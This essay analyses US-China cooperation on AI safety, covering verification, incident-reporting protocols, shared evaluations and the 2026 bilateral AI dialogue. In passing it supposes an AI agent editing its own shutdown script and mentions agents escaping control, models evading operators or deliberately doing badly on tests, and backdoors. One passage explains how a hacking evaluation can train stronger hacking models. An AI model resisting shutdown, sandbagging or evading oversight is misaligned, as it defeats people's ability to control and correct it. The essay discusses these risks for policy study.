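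| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Very unlikely | Minimal | Little, if they avoid security topics | No access to AI systems, but states can bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure (shared software or computing power) | Possible, but probably small | Possible, though partners could notice misuse | Little for testing software, more for national computing systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
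| Evaluations (tests of abilities and safeguards) | Only indirectly, if developers chase scores | Yes, if partners share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Yes for cyber tests, little for tests of bias | Little for shared question sets, more for joint tests |

On this basis, Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within each pair or advise governments to avoid the harder two.

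Verification here means confirming an existing claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The checker doesn't have to discover anything new about the model. The Open Skies Treaty worked similarly, letting its members fly over each other's territory only with sensors whose resolution they had agreed on beforehand. Research on verification methods is less sensitive than using them, since an inspector in a data centre could learn about its chips and security systems.

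Protocols are low-risk largely because they contain what both sides already know, which also limits what a rival can learn from them. Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by risk and leave the benefits of each to later research. The least dangerous areas may not be the ones that would most improve safety practice in China. A Chinese evaluator, for example, would probably gain more from a good test for deception than from an agreed definition of it.

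Scientists from rival countries have cooperated more than their governments have. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

### Better brakes

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, presents a warier view of technical cooperation. It describes three ways safety work can make a rival's AI more capable.

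Some safety techniques can directly serve a rival's other goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so it can teach the model to respect freedom and equality or to repeat Communist Party ideology. Developers can also repurpose a technique, for example by using a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Researchers study what happens inside models mainly to find out whether they are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient models, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because they are short of chips.

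The first example is a weaker argument for secrecy than the others, because developers in both countries already know how to use human feedback. The third is hard to act on, because nobody can tell in advance which discovery about a model's internals will suggest a better design.

RAND also worries that sharing safety methods, or "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously" even if the methods work as intended. If a model becomes more reliable, for instance, an army might use it for tasks it is still not reliable enough to do. American officials similarly feared that if they gave Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, the better control might encourage it to keep the weapons readier to fire.

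Chinese researchers may well discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly accepts this objection but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. The best Chinese open-weight model was about six months behind in July 2026, so a secret that delays Chinese developers by three months would account for half of that gap. But if the secret is a safety method, Chinese models are also less safe for those three months, and anyone can download many of those models.

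RAND would prefer to discuss non-technical matters instead: risk-management frameworks, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. These overlap with what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so both groups agree on the easiest place to start. They differ more on verification, which is technical work. RAND also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of it.

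### An incident report and a hacking test

Rivals can share a standard form for incident reports fairly safely. Suppose an AI agent in a Shanghai laboratory edits the script meant to shut it down. Under an agreed protocol, China would tell the United States when this happened, what kind of system was involved, whether the agent reached anything outside the laboratory, and what stopped it. China would not share the model's weights, its training data or the details of the task. American evaluators could then check whether their own models did the same thing.

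An incident report makes no model more capable. A rival learns from it that one of China's models can edit the script, but hardly anything about how to build that model. A report of an attack on a power station could expose secrets, so the form would have to leave out the station's weaknesses. Reporting gives nobody access to anybody else's computers. The main danger is that a government reports selectively or makes something up.

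The two sides would first have to agree on what an incident is, how serious it must be before they report it, and who may see the report. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing public databases rely on news articles, which miss incidents that companies keep quiet. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes another exchange that would reveal very little. Each country would commit to testing any AI for bias towards escalation or against particular countries before using it to advise on nuclear, military or crisis decisions. Neither would have to hand over weights, code or classified data, though it would be hard to check that the other had run the tests.

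Sharing a test of a model's hacking ability is much riskier. The test usually has three parts: a set of software flaws to attack, a program that scores each attempt, and instructions that get the best performance out of the model. A safety team uses these parts to find out how dangerous a model is, but a developer can also use the first two to make it more dangerous.

Suppose the test has 200 tasks and a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts (the numbers are invented). The developer runs the model 50 times on each task, producing 10,000 attempts and about 500 successes. The marking program identifies the successes, and the developer trains the model to do more of what worked. The improved model succeeds more often, including on some tasks it had never solved, and the developer repeats the process.

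Moonshot found that security tasks in training had helped make Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking, which supports this concern. But the company already had suitable tasks and did not need American test questions. An allied test would therefore strengthen a Chinese developer only to the extent that it was better than tests the developer could write or download.

The instructions are sensitive because sharing one that helps a rival measure its models properly may also improve the rival's products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and later became part of how some developers run their models.

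Allied evaluators could share part of such a test by explaining how many attempts to allow and how to recognise a model that is deliberately doing badly, while keeping the tasks private. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure environments in which one side can run a test without seeing the other's test data. A rival would still have to trust that the hidden questions were fair.

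### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its national security. The most important decisions would be domestic, and the two countries would exchange information to help each other make them.

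Exchange would improve safety methods on both sides, for example through discussions of how to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. It would also show each government what the other was doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that the other side is neglecting safety in a reckless race. That assumption can produce a security dilemma even when both sides are fairly careful.

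He does not ask either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't rely on that statement alone, but a detailed conversation will often reveal whether the officials have thought about the risk. This seems right, but a well-informed official could still represent a government that does nothing, and most of the people in the talks would not be the ones who decide when DeepSeek or Zhipu releases a model.

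Talks can look suspicious because they can give one country insight into another's AI work. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that dialogue would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read that might decide to reveal less.

For technical methods, Sheehan suggests comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. If the technical details are too sensitive, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing.

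RAND's point about brakes applies to Sheehan's example. Suppose "25% safer" means that each use of a model does a quarter less harm, and the extra capability leads people to use it 2% more. Total harm is then 0.75 × 1.02, or about 77% of what it was. But if the developer responds to the improvement by allowing a third more risky use, total harm is 0.75 × 1.33, which is about the same as before. Allies would have to estimate both the technique's effect on the model, which Sheehan's comparison covers, and how people then use the model, which is RAND's concern and much harder to predict.

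An advantage of Sheehan's plan is that it can work without a change in China's motives. If Chinese leaders already want to keep AI under control, better methods help them do it. If they don't, the plan achieves little. Sheehan also admits that it may not be enough as the technology advances.

### Chips for safety?

Sheehan warns against using the talks to trade more Chinese work on safety for looser American chip controls. He argues that safety is too complex and changes too fast for a government to make progress on it as a half-hearted concession. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only that trade.

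China and India joined the ozone treaty after its members offered to help pay their costs. Compliance with a similar bargain over AI safety would be much harder to check, because a company could run many tests and report good results from only the easy ones.

A narrower bargain would be easier to defend. China could offer something that outsiders can observe, such as access for independent evaluators before each major release, in exchange for access to chips. But if China then ended the evaluators' access, which it could do at short notice, the United States could not take back the chips it had sold. Renting computing power to China would suit such a deal better because the supplier can cut it off, although the American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals.

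Sheehan's position conflicts with what many people in the Chinese industry want. The request Graylin and colleagues heard most often in Shanghai was for removal from American sanctions lists. A joint paper from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) reports that in October 2025, American and Chinese delegations to an earlier dialogue said high-level negotiation might help with the Entity List, as well as with tariffs and rare earths. Neither came with an offer of safety measures in exchange, and the Chinese government has not publicly proposed such a trade.

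The United States could ease restrictions on safety research with Chinese organizations on its Entity List while still refusing to sell them chips. For example, it could state clearly that foreign researchers may discuss safety tests with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the list. That would remove an obstacle to safety work and give China almost no help in building stronger models.

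### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not hold another for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue. Months later, ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by an American diplomat who now works on AI safety, still described the details as "scant".

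Reuters reported in July that the US and China would hold talks in September, their first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

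Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). That night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own list the next day.

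*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers AI in three sentences, as the seventh of eight items. The two countries agree to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. But the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new term, though the Chinese text never uses it. The difference is harmless in itself, but two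 governments that can't agree on a name for the technology may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

Neither passage mentions testing methods. Bessent raised those on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) made this sound more settled than he had, stating that the dialogue "will" share testing methods.

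Bessent also said the countries would alert each other to serious incidents involving their models. He gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Thorbecke reported that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so his remark was at least a change of tone. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's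 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written texts, September | Which officials take part, what they discuss and how often they meet |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written texts, September | What counts as an incident, what each side must tell the other and when the channel opens |
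| An exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, November | Which tests, which institutions and how much detail |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen | Which decisions, and what involvement means |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks after Shenzhen | Nearly everything |

The two firmest commitments are to talk and to notify. Neither requires a developer in either country to test a model or delay a release. The exchange of testing practices would affect safety practice more directly, but only the American side has said on record that it expects this exchange.

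### Who would run the exchange?

Neither government seems to have a single body that can test models, act on the results and negotiate with the other country. In the United States, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models but has no power to stop a release. Bessent's Treasury negotiates but does not test AI. In China, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models, the internet regulator has power over companies, and CnAISDA represents Chinese experts abroad but has no testers of its own.

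RAND did not think the lack of an official Chinese safety institute should stop the Americans from engaging with China, since several Chinese institutions already did similar work. That reasoning works for conversations between experts, but an incident channel requires more. If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital at night, the person who answered in Washington would have to understand the problem, reach the company and have permission to tell Beijing. NASA had an address for its Chinese counterpart for years but often got no reply to its collision warnings.

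Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that the existing links between the two governments lack adequate speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The leaders' hotline and the defence telephone link were not designed for technical questions about a stolen model or an AI agent that has escaped control. The paper recommends a dedicated channel that connects officials to technically capable counterparts.

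A channel for emergencies won't by itself improve testing. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings as well, drawing on talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. They conclude that such meetings last when they follow a regular schedule, keep to a narrow subject and offer something useful to both sides. The present dialogue has a broad subject, the "risks and benefits" of AI.

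Earlier talks show why a narrow subject helps. According to ChinaTalk, some turned into "energetic airings of grievances" and unrelated disputes derailed others. Chinese state media have recently accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If Chinese officials raise chip controls at every meeting and Americans respond with complaints about distillation, they may never get to discussing the tests.

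The proposed extension of the Wolf Amendment's ban to all federal agencies could also hinder the exchange that Bessent said he expected. Unless the final rule has an exception, CAISI might need special permission to take part.

Joint testing is difficult even between two American companies. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They didn't reach an agreement, so CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory will probably need to begin with something simpler than a joint test.

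Unofficial contacts can help prepare for official talks. In Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing*, two former American security officials describe "quiet preparatory work" on loss of control over AI with counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing. People in such meetings can try out ideas without committing their governments, but the governments must still decide whether to adopt the good ones.

### Why the two sides started talking

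The United States continued to exclude China even as it pursued talks. China remained outside the institute network, and the new restrictions on renting chips took effect on 19 November, while leaders were still meeting in Shenzhen. Chinese state media and commentators treated the talks as a sign of American weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, which would mean that exclusion had failed. Chinese models had indeed come close enough to the frontier to worry American officials.

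China had not been refusing to join talks, which weakens any claim by American supporters of the controls that pressure made it do so. Chinese experts had wanted a place in international safety discussions since at least 2024, and the controls were already in force when the two governments met in Geneva that year. China also promised no new safety measure in the September text, although successful pressure should have produced one.

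Dangerous incidents explain more of the timing. On 8 May, a week before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model made a new dialogue urgent. Xiao, writing in China in September, cited the growing number of incidents involving frontier AI. The only new mechanism the governments agreed on was for incidents, as we would expect if incidents had alarmed them.

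However, relations between the United States and China were improving overall. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, more than their countries' leaders had ever held in a year. The two countries were cutting tariffs and setting up a trade board. According to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News, the September summit also produced a plan to improve military crisis communications. Better relations probably explain why the leaders were meeting, and the incidents probably explain why their discussions included AI.

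Incidents can't be necessary for dialogue either, because Biden and Xi put AI on their agenda in 2023, before any of these happened. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, gives a simpler reason for dialogue in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He worked to keep the American lead in AI and believed that such intense competition made diplomacy essential. Exclusion and dialogue were part of the same policy, so a return to dialogue doesn't prove that its supporters have changed their minds about exclusion.

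### Allies outside the room

America's allies could gain from the talks without attending. If Chinese developers adopt a better test for loss of control, people in Canada and Japan are safer too. An official American exchange with China would also make it politically easier for other members of the institute network to work with Chinese evaluators, as Singapore already does.

The exchange could cause disputes over who owns the methods. Much of what CAISI knows about testing comes from work with other institutes, including the British one, with which it tested Kimi K3. Anyone can pass on Inspect, because it is public, but not private test data or unpublished results. If British officials thought that material they gave CAISI might reach Shanghai, they could start to withhold some of it, and cooperation among the allies would suffer. A rule that neither institute passes on the other's private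 material without permission would resolve most of this problem.

Alerts raise a similar problem. A bilateral channel would carry a warning from Beijing to Washington, but an AI agent outside human control could just as easily attack computers in France. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, so it has not made France's promise to share information on serious incidents. It may well warn its allies by other means, but the September texts do not require it to. China might also refuse to send sensitive reports if it expected Washington to pass them on.

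Allies have the most to lose from a bargain over chips. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China partly to support American policy. If Washington relaxed its controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, Dutch and Japanese companies would have given up sales for a policy that the United States had traded away. The two governments would have had no say in whether the promises were worth it, and they might be slower to join the next set of controls.
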